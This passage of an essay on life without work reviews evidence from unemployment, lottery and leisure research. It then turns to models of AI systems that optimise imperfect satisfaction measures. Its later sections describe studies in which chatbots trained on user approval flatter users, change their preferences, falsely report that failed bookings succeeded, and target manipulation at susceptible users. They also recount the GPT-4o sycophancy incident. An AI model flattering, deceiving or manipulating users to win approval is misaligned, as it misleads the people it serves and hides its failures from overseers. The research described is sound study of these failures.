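Unemployment looks like much better evidence for the pessimists. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet the number of library books they borrowed fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, jobs give people a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, shared goals, a recognised position and regular activity.

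But the villagers had also lost their income, and with it any confidence about the future. AI could take away people's jobs with or without making them poor, so it matters how much of the damage comes from losing work and how much from losing income.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and pay in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had very few opportunities to work. Some got a part-time job, some got the same amount of money without working, and a comparison group got neither. The job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66 per cent of those with jobs were willing to keep working without pay. This is strong evidence that work can matter apart from pay. But the participants lived in a camp with little else to do, so the experiment may overstate what a job adds to the life of someone with hobbies, friends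 and freedom to travel.

Unemployed people lose respectability, among other things. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues followed long-term unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their days changed little, since they had no job before or after, but they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job reported hardly any change in satisfaction. The most likely explanation is that society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. If so, some of the misery of unemployment might disappear in a society where hardly anyone had a job.

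Retirement has mixed effects on health. Because poor health makes many people retire, researchers study these effects through rules that lead some people to stop work earlier than others. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent at 62, when many claim a state pension and stop work. By contrast, Hans Bloemen and colleagues found that a temporary offer of early retirement reduced male Dutch civil servants' risk of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the United States with European countries and found that people in their early sixties had worse memory where pension rules encouraged earlier retirement.

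The effects of not working vary across these findings. Retirement can remove a stressful job or a reason to get out of the house, and whether it helps probably depends on the job and on what replaces it. A small amount of work may also be enough to help considerably. In a British survey that followed people over time, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that moving from no job to eight hours or less of paid work a week was associated with about as much improvement in mental health as moving to a full-time job, although healthier people may also have found it easier to get work. Eight hours is roughly half the fifteen-hour week that Keynes thought would keep people contented.

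### Video games and the hours young men work

In most of this research, the need for income changed while the attractions of free time stayed much the same. Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst examined the opposite case, in which leisure improved. Between 2000 and 2015, American men aged 21 to 30 cut their working time by 203 hours a year (12 per cent), while men aged 31 to 55 cut theirs by 163 hours (8 per cent). They asked whether better video games could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

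Aguiar and colleagues first estimated how people use extra free time. When young men's leisure increases by 1 per cent for any reason, their time on games and other recreational computing increases by more than 2 per cent. The economists call such an activity a leisure luxury. Between 2004–2007 and 2012–2015, young men's leisure rose by about 2.3 hours a week, or roughly 4 per cent. Based on that rise alone, recreational computing should have increased by about 10 per cent. It increased by close to 60 per cent, from 3.3 to 5.2 hours a week, and they attributed most of the excess to improvements in the technology.

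From this they calculated, in a 2017 version of the study, that better games and computers had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 per cent, or at most a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. This reduction would account for 38 to 79 per cent of the difference between younger and older men.

The method is ingenious, but it counts anything else that made gaming more popular as an improvement in technology. If young men played more because their friends had started to, for example, the estimate would be too high. Employment among young American men also recovered during the 2010s, while games kept improving. Better games probably drew some men away from work, but a weak job market was at least as important.

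In surveys, young men without a degree reported being happier over this period, even as their employment fell. Working less in their twenties may still lower their earnings in their forties, because they gain less experience. This loss would matter far less if AI had made most careers unnecessary.

### Why rank stays scarce

Jobs also give people rank, which is a positional good. A society can build a warm house for every family, but only a tenth of families can live in the best tenth of houses. In a *Times of Israel* blog post about life after scarcity, Smith gives the example of places at Oxford and Harvard. If 100 applicants compete for ten places and all their families pay for twice as much tutoring, 90 applicants will still be rejected.

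People care more about rank in some things than in others. In the 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at a school of public health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. About half preferred to earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, rather than $100,000 where others earned $200,000. Respondents cared most about rank when it came to attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least when it came to holiday time. More free time could therefore make most people better off even if everyone got it, but becoming more attractive would be worth less if everyone else did too.

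Ditlev-Simonsen (2026), in *Keynes' predictions meet AI*, argues that Keynes went wrong by expecting the desire for status to diminish. This criticism is a little unfair, since Keynes allowed that the desire might be insatiable, but he does seem to have underestimated how much of their new wealth people would spend on status.

Sumit Agarwal, Vyacheslav Mikhed and Barry Scholnick measured what such spending can do to people who gained nothing themselves by studying the neighbours of lottery winners in a Canadian province where postcodes often cover only about a dozen households. Because chance set the size of each prize, they could compare the neighbours of people who had won different amounts. For each additional C$1,000 in the prize, bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours rose by about 2.4 per cent. Neighbours who went bankrupt after larger wins owned more cars and other visible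 possessions, but had no more in savings, which other people could not see.

The most likely explanation is that some neighbours borrowed to keep up with the winner. Bankruptcy is rare, so a rise of 2.4 per cent affects very few people, and the study doesn't show how the other neighbours felt. But nobody on the street became poorer when the prize arrived, so the winner's gain alone was enough to harm a few neighbours.

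AI could intensify this rivalry if it made a few people very rich while everyone else lived on a modest allowance. It could also weaken some forms of rivalry, because a car that anyone could have for almost nothing would not impress the neighbours. People would then probably compete for things that were still scarce, such as land with a view, political influence, athletic success or the attention of people they admired.

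A greater variety of contests could also make rivalry less painful. If 1,000 people compete at a single activity, only ten can be in the top 1 per cent. If they all compete at 50 activities and success at one is unrelated to success at the others, about 39 per cent will be in the top 1 per cent at something, because the chance of missing out every time is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. In practice, talents overlap and most people would specialise. Winning also brings little status if nobody else cares about the activity. Still, a society with many respected pursuits would leave fewer people feeling like failures than one that ranked everyone by income.

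Calhoun's mice had no such variety. They competed for places in 14 groups, and the losers could not start a fifteenth elsewhere.

### No need for jobs, or no need for effort

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. He considers this a harder problem than what people would do without jobs. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two conditions. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all paid work, but people still have to exercise to keep fit and study to learn. In deep redundancy, even that effort is pointless, because tiny robots could condition a person's muscles overnight and an AI could edit new knowledge into the brain.

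Deep redundancy would extend to family life. According to The Independent, Bostrom suggests that a machine could become such a good parent that people who looked after their own children would slightly harm them.

For shallow redundancy, Bostrom proposes a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through activities such as art, sport, conversation and enjoying nature. His answers to deep redundancy are more speculative. People could feel intense pleasure and appreciate beauty with enhanced minds. They could also take on what he calls artificial purpose, which means tasks set to give them something to strive for. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one such arrangement, in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a real reason to make the effort. Bostrom also points to religious ritual and to honouring one's ancestors, since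 a machine can't observe a fast on someone else's behalf.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict how much each weightlifter would lift, and the contest would lose its suspense. And if people had artificial bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one.

On the simpler question of whether people give up an activity once machines do it better, a little evidence suggests that those who enjoy it still find it worthwhile. Chess computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, yet the largest chess website now has more than 200 million registered accounts. People still run marathons decades after cars made running long distances unnecessary, and knit jumpers that cost more than shop-bought ones.

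However, these people live in a world where most other effort still matters. A chess player may also be a nurse or a mother, and nobody has observed a person for whom every activity is optional. Evidence of this kind also can't settle Bostrom's philosophical question, even if it shows how people feel. Hammerton notes that, on one prominent theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value, so a person in deep redundancy could feel fulfilled and still lack meaning. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

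### Living among people who still work

The research on lotteries, cash payments and retirement therefore applies only to shallow redundancy, and even there it has a serious weakness. A Swedish lottery winner lives among people who still have jobs, and she can go back to work if she gets bored because employers will still want her. Nearly all of the prizes in the Swedish studies also date from before personalised social media feeds, so winners faced weaker temptations in their free time than people do now. The OpenResearch participants did have such feeds, but only about 11 extra minutes a day to spend on them.

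A whole society without work might fare better than these individuals in one respect. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim analysed surveys of more than half a million Americans and found that mood improves at weekends nearly as much for unemployed people as for those with jobs. The unemployed have no work to escape from, so much of the benefit probably comes from other people being free at the same time. Someone who stops work alone spends most weekdays without friends, but would have company if everyone else stopped too.

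A few communities come closer to the kind of abundance AI might bring. In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits among all its members, and within a few years each adult was getting about $4,000 a year. Randall Akee and colleagues found that parents did not work less. Children from the poorest families stayed in school about a year longer and were less likely to commit minor crimes. The payments reached everyone in the community and did not produce the decline pessimists would expect, but they were too small to replace a job.

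In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that casino profits paid each adult member of the Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux of Minnesota around $1 million a year, and that almost none of the roughly 480 members had a job. The article included no measurements of their health or satisfaction. If the members consented, a survey comparing them with similar families elsewhere would test shallow redundancy more directly than any study of lottery winners, although the test would be imperfect because their neighbours still go to work.

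## Models of an AI that maximises human satisfaction

AI systems would probably choose many of the options shown to people deciding how to spend their extra free time. Developers train such systems to raise a satisfaction target, which is a measure of how well the system satisfies people, such as how long they use it or how highly they rate it. No such measure exactly matches the good the system does. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulations to study what happens when a system pushes an imperfect measure very high. These models and simulations can show how harm would arise, but not how often.

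### Appeal and benefit

Suppose an option's appeal (A) is its real benefit to a person (B) plus a bias that comes from the person's mismatched drives (E):

A = B + E

The system can observe appeal but not benefit. If B and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero, the expected benefit of an option with appeal A is

A × var(B) / (var(B) + var(E))

where var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. If the bias is three times as spread out as the benefit, its variance is nine times as large, so only a tenth of the appeal is benefit. An option with an appeal of 10 has an expected benefit of 1.

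A system that searches through more options will find more appealing ones. If benefit has a standard deviation of 1, the most appealing of 1,000 options will have an appeal of about 10.2 and a benefit of about 1.0 on average, while the most beneficial will have a benefit of about 3.2. Among a million options, the most appealing will have a benefit of about 1.5 and the most beneficial about 4.9.

In the model so far, the person misses more than two-thirds of the available benefit but isn't harmed, since a more appealing option is still better on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the same formula for AI systems trained on an imperfect score, and point out that if the effect it describes were the only problem, real performance would always rise with the score. In their experiments with language models, real performance rose and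 then fell, so there must have been another cause.

### How waste becomes harm

The formula leaves out what people give up when they choose an option. If an option with a benefit of 1 takes up an evening that would otherwise have been worth 2, choosing it leaves the person worse off.

The formula also assumes that extreme biases are as rare as a normal distribution implies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme biases are rare enough and independent of benefit, and benefit has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps increasing the expected benefit. They also proved that if extreme biases are much more common than extreme benefits, the most appealing options end up no better on average than an option picked at random.

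A simplified example shows why. Suppose the bias of ordinary options varies only as much as their benefit does, but one option in 1,000 is a "hook" with a bias of 20. The system picks at random from the options whose appeal is above some minimum.

| Minimum appeal | Average benefit if hooks are worth 0 on average | Average benefit if hooks are worth −2 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
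| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

At a minimum of 6, hardly any ordinary option qualifies, so about 99 per cent of what the system offers is hooks. In the middle column, this only cancels the benefit of having the system. The last column shows harm because it also assumes that benefit falls at extreme appeal, as it might if a game compelling enough to be a hook also made its players lose sleep. A developer who tested the system only at a minimum of 2 would see no difference between the two columns.

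Which case real systems resemble is an open question. Extreme scores seemed rare in the trained reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, but the researchers doubted that error and benefit are independent in practice.

### Lehman's simulation

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) built an early model of a person surrounded by lures. The simulated person, or agent, moves around a grid of 64 squares, some of which meet one of its five needs. These follow the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (realising one's potential). The agent always attends to its lowest unmet need and goes to the most attractive square it remembers for that need, regardless of how well the square meets it.

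Each need runs from 0 to 100 and falls by 1 every step. An ordinary square adds 7 a step to the need it serves, a net gain of 6, so an empty need takes about 17 steps to fill. Lehman then added squares for belonging that attracted the agent more strongly but filled the need more slowly. If they fill it at a quarter of the usual rate, the net gain is 0.75 a step, and filling the need takes 133 steps. A full bodily need runs out after 100 steps, so the agent has to leave and eat before its need for belonging is full. It has little time left for esteem or self-actualisation.

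Agents in grids with these lures met fewer needs on average and spent more time engaged. They did worse when the lures nourished them less.

In a second experiment, an algorithm redesigned the grid over many generations. When Lehman set it to increase the number of needs met, engagement rose as well. When he set it to increase engagement, both measures rose at first, which would have reassured anyone watching. The algorithm then settled on grids full of attractive squares that provided little nourishment, and the number of needs met fell. This happened even though every need in the model has a point at which it is satisfied, so satiation offers little protection if a product can delay it.

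Lehman largely built this outcome into the model. The agent never learns that an attractive square nourishes it poorly, whereas even gull chicks come to prefer realistic heads. Lehman also doesn't claim that Maslow's ranking is accurate. The simulation usefully shows a mechanism, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the benefit that any system can gain from a given number of comparisons in which people say which of two options they prefer. The limit rises only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In the simplest case, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40 per cent. A system that optimises harder than its data justify risks optimising for errors. The proof assumes that the comparisons reflect real benefit, apart from random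 noise. If mismatched drives sway people's answers, a system given more comparisons will mainly learn what tempts them.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) shares Lehman's aim of building systems that help people flourish. It proposes choosing training data and tests for that purpose, whereas most current work tries only to prevent harm. The paper, by researchers at several universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a research programme and does not provide evidence that the approach works.

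### Impulsive and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user who, unlike Lehman's agent, has an opinion about how to spend their time and sometimes acts against it. They also assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users better off, so greed can't explain the result.

The user looks at one item after another. Their considered self values each item at v on average until it has had enough, which happens after each item with probability 1 − q. Their impulsive self reaches for the next item with probability p, whatever the considered self thinks. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. An average visit lasts

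1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p) items

and its value to the considered self is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those they consumed after they had had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. In the table, v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each.

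| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

With p at 0.95, a visit would last 24 items and be worth −9, so the user would stay away. A platform that maximised use would set p at about 0.91, where visits last 15 items and are worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use always reduces the value of visits to zero when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. As the platform made its content more moreish, it would see use climb steadily until people suddenly quit.

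The platform can't tell from the length of visits whether its content has become better or only more moreish. If visits double from 5 items to 10, the value of a visit doubles to 20 when the content has become interesting for longer (q has risen to 0.9), but halves to 5 when it has only become more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Time spent is a reasonable guide to the value of a visit when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

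The time people spend on something can be a misleading measure of their satisfaction, even when they aren't acting on impulse. For example, people may spend longer watching a long series of instructional videos than one clear video that solves their problem.

The model may understate the harm, because its users foresee how a visit will go and stay away if the visit would leave them worse off. Real people underestimate their own weakness, and many stay on a platform because their friends are there. The model also assumes the considered self is always right, which is convenient but doubtful. Some people probably regret a pleasant evening only because they think they ought to have been working.

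### Changing what people want

A system can also raise its score by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove their tastes towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did so less strongly. When the recommendations were random, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

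The team then penalised the recommender for shifting users' tastes away from what they would have been under random recommendations. This reduced the manipulation, and the recommender still generated engagement. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how much real feeds change people's tastes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive with an imaginary user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob one, but seeing it changes his preferences, and he awards 100 points for each one after that. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that plans only one step ahead has a different problem,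 because it will choose clickbait that pleases people now but reduces their trust later.

Judging everything by a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him believing them.

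The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones. They can't distinguish teaching from manipulation, because that depends on how the change comes about and whether the person has good reason to welcome it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets and found that each either encourages questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious targets lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the action to inaction, which would rule out any action in Bob's case.

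This problem could grow with abundance. A system rewarded for satisfying people could earn more reward by making them want what AI can supply cheaply, such as conversation with a chatbot, instead of houses or human company.

### Four satisfaction targets

Time spent using a system is the easiest target to measure and among the easiest to raise without helping anyone. The system could make people want more of its content, spread its help over ten short sessions when one would do, or leave a problem half solved so that the person has to come back.

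Approval measures, such as star ratings, at least record users' opinions, and they can diverge from time spent, as the audit of Twitter's feed found. But people usually give ratings immediately. Laukkonen and colleagues note that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A system could also raise its ratings by hiding its mistakes. The average will also rise if dissatisfied users leave.

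Reported life satisfaction covers a person's whole life, so one flattering conversation will hardly affect it, but real improvements hardly affect it either. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as that of winning $100,000 in a Swedish lottery, a developer would need to compare two groups of nearly 10,000 people each. The effect might also take months to appear, whereas clicks provide feedback within seconds.

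Because the signal is so weak, changing how people answer the survey may be easier than changing how they live. A system could prompt people to answer at weekends, when moods are better, or encourage them to compare themselves with people who are worse off. The average could also hide a few people who suffer badly, as average gambling losses do.

Considered judgement means what people would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them calmly. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, were wiser and had more time to think.

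Of the four targets, this is probably the closest to what people mean by an AI that serves them, but nobody can observe it directly. A system would have to predict what people would conclude, and if it optimised that prediction hard enough, it would exploit the prediction's errors, as with any other measure. If developers asked people to actually deliberate, the system could steer them by choosing which facts and arguments they saw first. People can also think carefully and still be wrong, as Derek was about poetry. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that human reflection would ever converge on a single coherent answer.

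The better targets are therefore slower and harder to measure, which gives developers an ongoing reason to use the worse ones. A reasonable compromise is to train mainly on behaviour but check the results against slower measures. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after visits of different lengths to see whether longer visits are worth more to them. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. That would be a useful check but a poor target, because a system trained to stop people overstaying could succeed by discouraging them from visiting at all. Lerman similarly recommends that researchers separately measure what people do, what they prefer and what they value.

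### Telling a craving from a wish

Many of these problems arise because the system observes only people's behaviour. A capable AI could recognise, as a good friend can, that someone wants a cigarette and also wants to give up smoking, and it could help them resist. This is the best reason to expect AI to differ from earlier tuned stimuli such as slot machines, which can't understand the people who use them.

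Lehman tested an early version of this idea with a language model from OpenAI. He gave it logs of what the agents in his grid had done, such as 280 minutes of social media between work and a meal, and asked whether the person was growing and flourishing. The model consistently distinguished agents in the grid with lures from agents in the ordinary one. But it misjudged another group of agents who were thriving on social media, for instance because they had found a supportive community of creative people. When the system could also ask agents how they felt, it reliably told the two kinds of heavy user apart.

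The agents' answers also came from a language model, which followed a description of what each agent was supposed to feel. Real people are harder to read because they hide things and misunderstand themselves. Still, language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a poor understanding of people is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

Even when an AI understands a person well, it can be unclear what help they want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users authorise a system to hold them to their long-term goals, but oppose systems that impose such goals. This doesn't settle Alice's case, because she has authorised both the refusal and the order. A delay might help, as with the screen-time limits that took effect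 the next day. If Alice could cancel her rule from tomorrow but not for tonight, she would stay in charge without letting each craving override the rule.

However, understanding a craving is just as useful for exploiting it. A system that could estimate benefit and bias separately could rank options by their benefit, their total appeal or even their bias, depending on its training target. With an AI that understood why its problem gambler had stopped playing, Sky Bet could have written him a more tempting offer to return.

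Developers' sources of income influence which target they choose. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human well-being. They want developers to replace optimising with satisficing, or aiming for a result that is good enough. In the example with hooks, a system that accepted any option with an appeal above 4 did much better than one that required 6. But satisficing works only if the developer knows where to stop, which can't be determined from the appeal scores alone.

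O'Neill and colleagues are right that incentives matter, but they are less convincing when they blame growth itself. A company paid for each customer who quits smoking can grow by helping people resist a craving. Removing the profit motive isn't enough to protect users. The platform's only goal in Kleinberg and colleagues' model was to make its users better off, yet it served them badly because it measured the wrong thing.

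## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot developers have long trained their models to earn high approval ratings from users. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate or their advice worse. The ratings are a likely cause, because people often rate an answer higher when it takes their side.

### From a rating to a habit

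A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. In the classic method of turning it into an assistant, paid raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that developers now also train on artificial data based on written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

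A slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. In the usual model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s is an answer's score. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, one of them flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. Its score is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. With that penalty, the highest-scoring policy multiplies the original odds of flattery by exp(0.41 / β). If the chatbot flattered users in half its answers before training, the results are as follows.

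| Strength of penalty (β) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Four in ten raters preferred the plainer answer, but when the penalty is weak, hardly any users get it. The example assumes that nothing else in training discourages flattery, which is rarely true of commercial chatbots.

### Why people reward agreement

In one evolutionary explanation, people lived in small groups and depended on allies. Someone who backed you in a quarrel risked making enemies, so their agreement was a fairly reliable sign of support. People who enjoyed agreement, and felt uneasy without it, may have been better at keeping their allies. A chatbot gives the same sign without risking anything, and it cannot help its user in person as an ally could.

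The mismatch explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Foragers relied on one another, and an adviser that agrees with everyone at any hour is new. But there is little direct evidence that a taste for agreement helped people survive or have children, or that selection acted on it separately from a general wish to belong.

There are also simpler explanations for users' preference for sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and to the pleasure of thinking well of oneself. These describe the preference more than they explain it, and both could have evolved.

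Another explanation requires no bias. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure she is right about a yes-or-no question, and thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or poor (right 60 per cent of the time). She should expect a good adviser to agree with her 74 per cent of the time and a poor one 56 per cent. If the adviser agrees, she should raise her estimate that the adviser is good from 50 to 57 per cent, and if the adviser disagrees, she should lower it to 37. She will therefore rate agreement more highly even though she cares only about accuracy.

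An experiment could separate these explanations by telling people that a chatbot agrees with everyone. Its agreement would then carry no information, so a purely rational preference for it should disappear. An evolved drive that responds to the cue should persist, just as people still like a sweet drink when they know it contains no sugar. Cheng's team ran a related test, in which some participants believed that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but flattery swayed their judgement about equally in both cases. The test doesn't settle the matter, because a drive that responds only to the cue would produce this result, even though a human ally's support might be expected to count for more.

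Training exploits the preference whatever its origin. The origin matters more for choosing remedies, because a warning label should work much better if the preference comes from a mistaken inference than if it comes from a drive.

### Learning which users to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its reward comes only from users. They began with a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users, who asked for emotional support, travel bookings, advice about a risky choice or political opinions, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

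Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded it. For example, users gave poor ratings when the chatbot told them a booking had failed, so it learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded.

The team then made the emotional-support setting more realistic. Only 2 per cent of users would approve of being encouraged to do something harmful, and their backgrounds contained hints of this. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sound advice. This raised its average rating without losing the approval of the other 98 per cent, who would have disapproved if it had encouraged them too.

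A developer could easily miss such behaviour. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained on users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

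Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made their simulated users exploitable, and no other training signal counteracted the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not show that commercial chatbots practise it. Sharma and colleagues have since tested a preference model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. Stricter selection did not much change how often the chatbot took over the user's judgement. This result is better than that of training on raw approval in the simulations, but the preference model still did little to correct the problem.

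In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that AI systems are submissive and sycophantic, with no desire for power, because people select them for being useful. Natural selection, by contrast, made organisms compete for resources, which gave many social animals, including humans, a drive to dominate. Heylighen finds this difference somewhat reassuring, but he thinks the real danger is that AI systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions.

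The argument gives a good reason to doubt that AI would acquire a drive to dominate in the way humans did. But an AI that tries to please people can also control them. Williams's booking chatbot had no goal except approval, and it deceived its users and steered them towards whatever made approval easier to get. The argument also applies less well to AI agents trained to complete tasks, since they can earn rewards by working around people as well as by pleasing them.

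### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval data contributed to a well-known failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began to praise virtually any idea a user had, including impractical and harmful ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

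The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

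OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks specifically tested for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

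### Flattering advice about quarrels

Cheng's team measured how common flattery was in 11 chatbots from seven developers. They looked at answers to 3,027 requests for advice and, among those that took an explicit position on what the person had done or planned to do, counted the share that endorsed it. The share was 39 per cent for human advisers and about 87 per cent for the chatbots. News reports usually give the gap, averaged with a second test, as "49% more often", which understates it because the figure is a difference in percentage points. The Decoder reports that the gap for individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points.

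However, a typical model took an explicit position on about 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the finding applies only to cases where chatbots pass judgement.

The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the chatbots sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. A model answering at random would do so about 50 per cent of the time, so this result alone is not strong evidence of flattery. To distinguish flattery from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the same models blamed posters whom readers had cleared. In a third test, which used statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the answers that took a position.

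Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives.

| Effect of the supportive reply, on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Own quarrel |
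|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. But people who discussed their own quarrel with the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again than those who used the critical one. Some called the flattering chatbot objective or fair.

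The experiments had no neutral adviser. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), explains that the team told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving way to criticism. Readers had agreed on who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real quarrels, so some of the participants who refused to apologise may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so the results don't show whether anyone lost a friend.

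### Conversations that reduce independence

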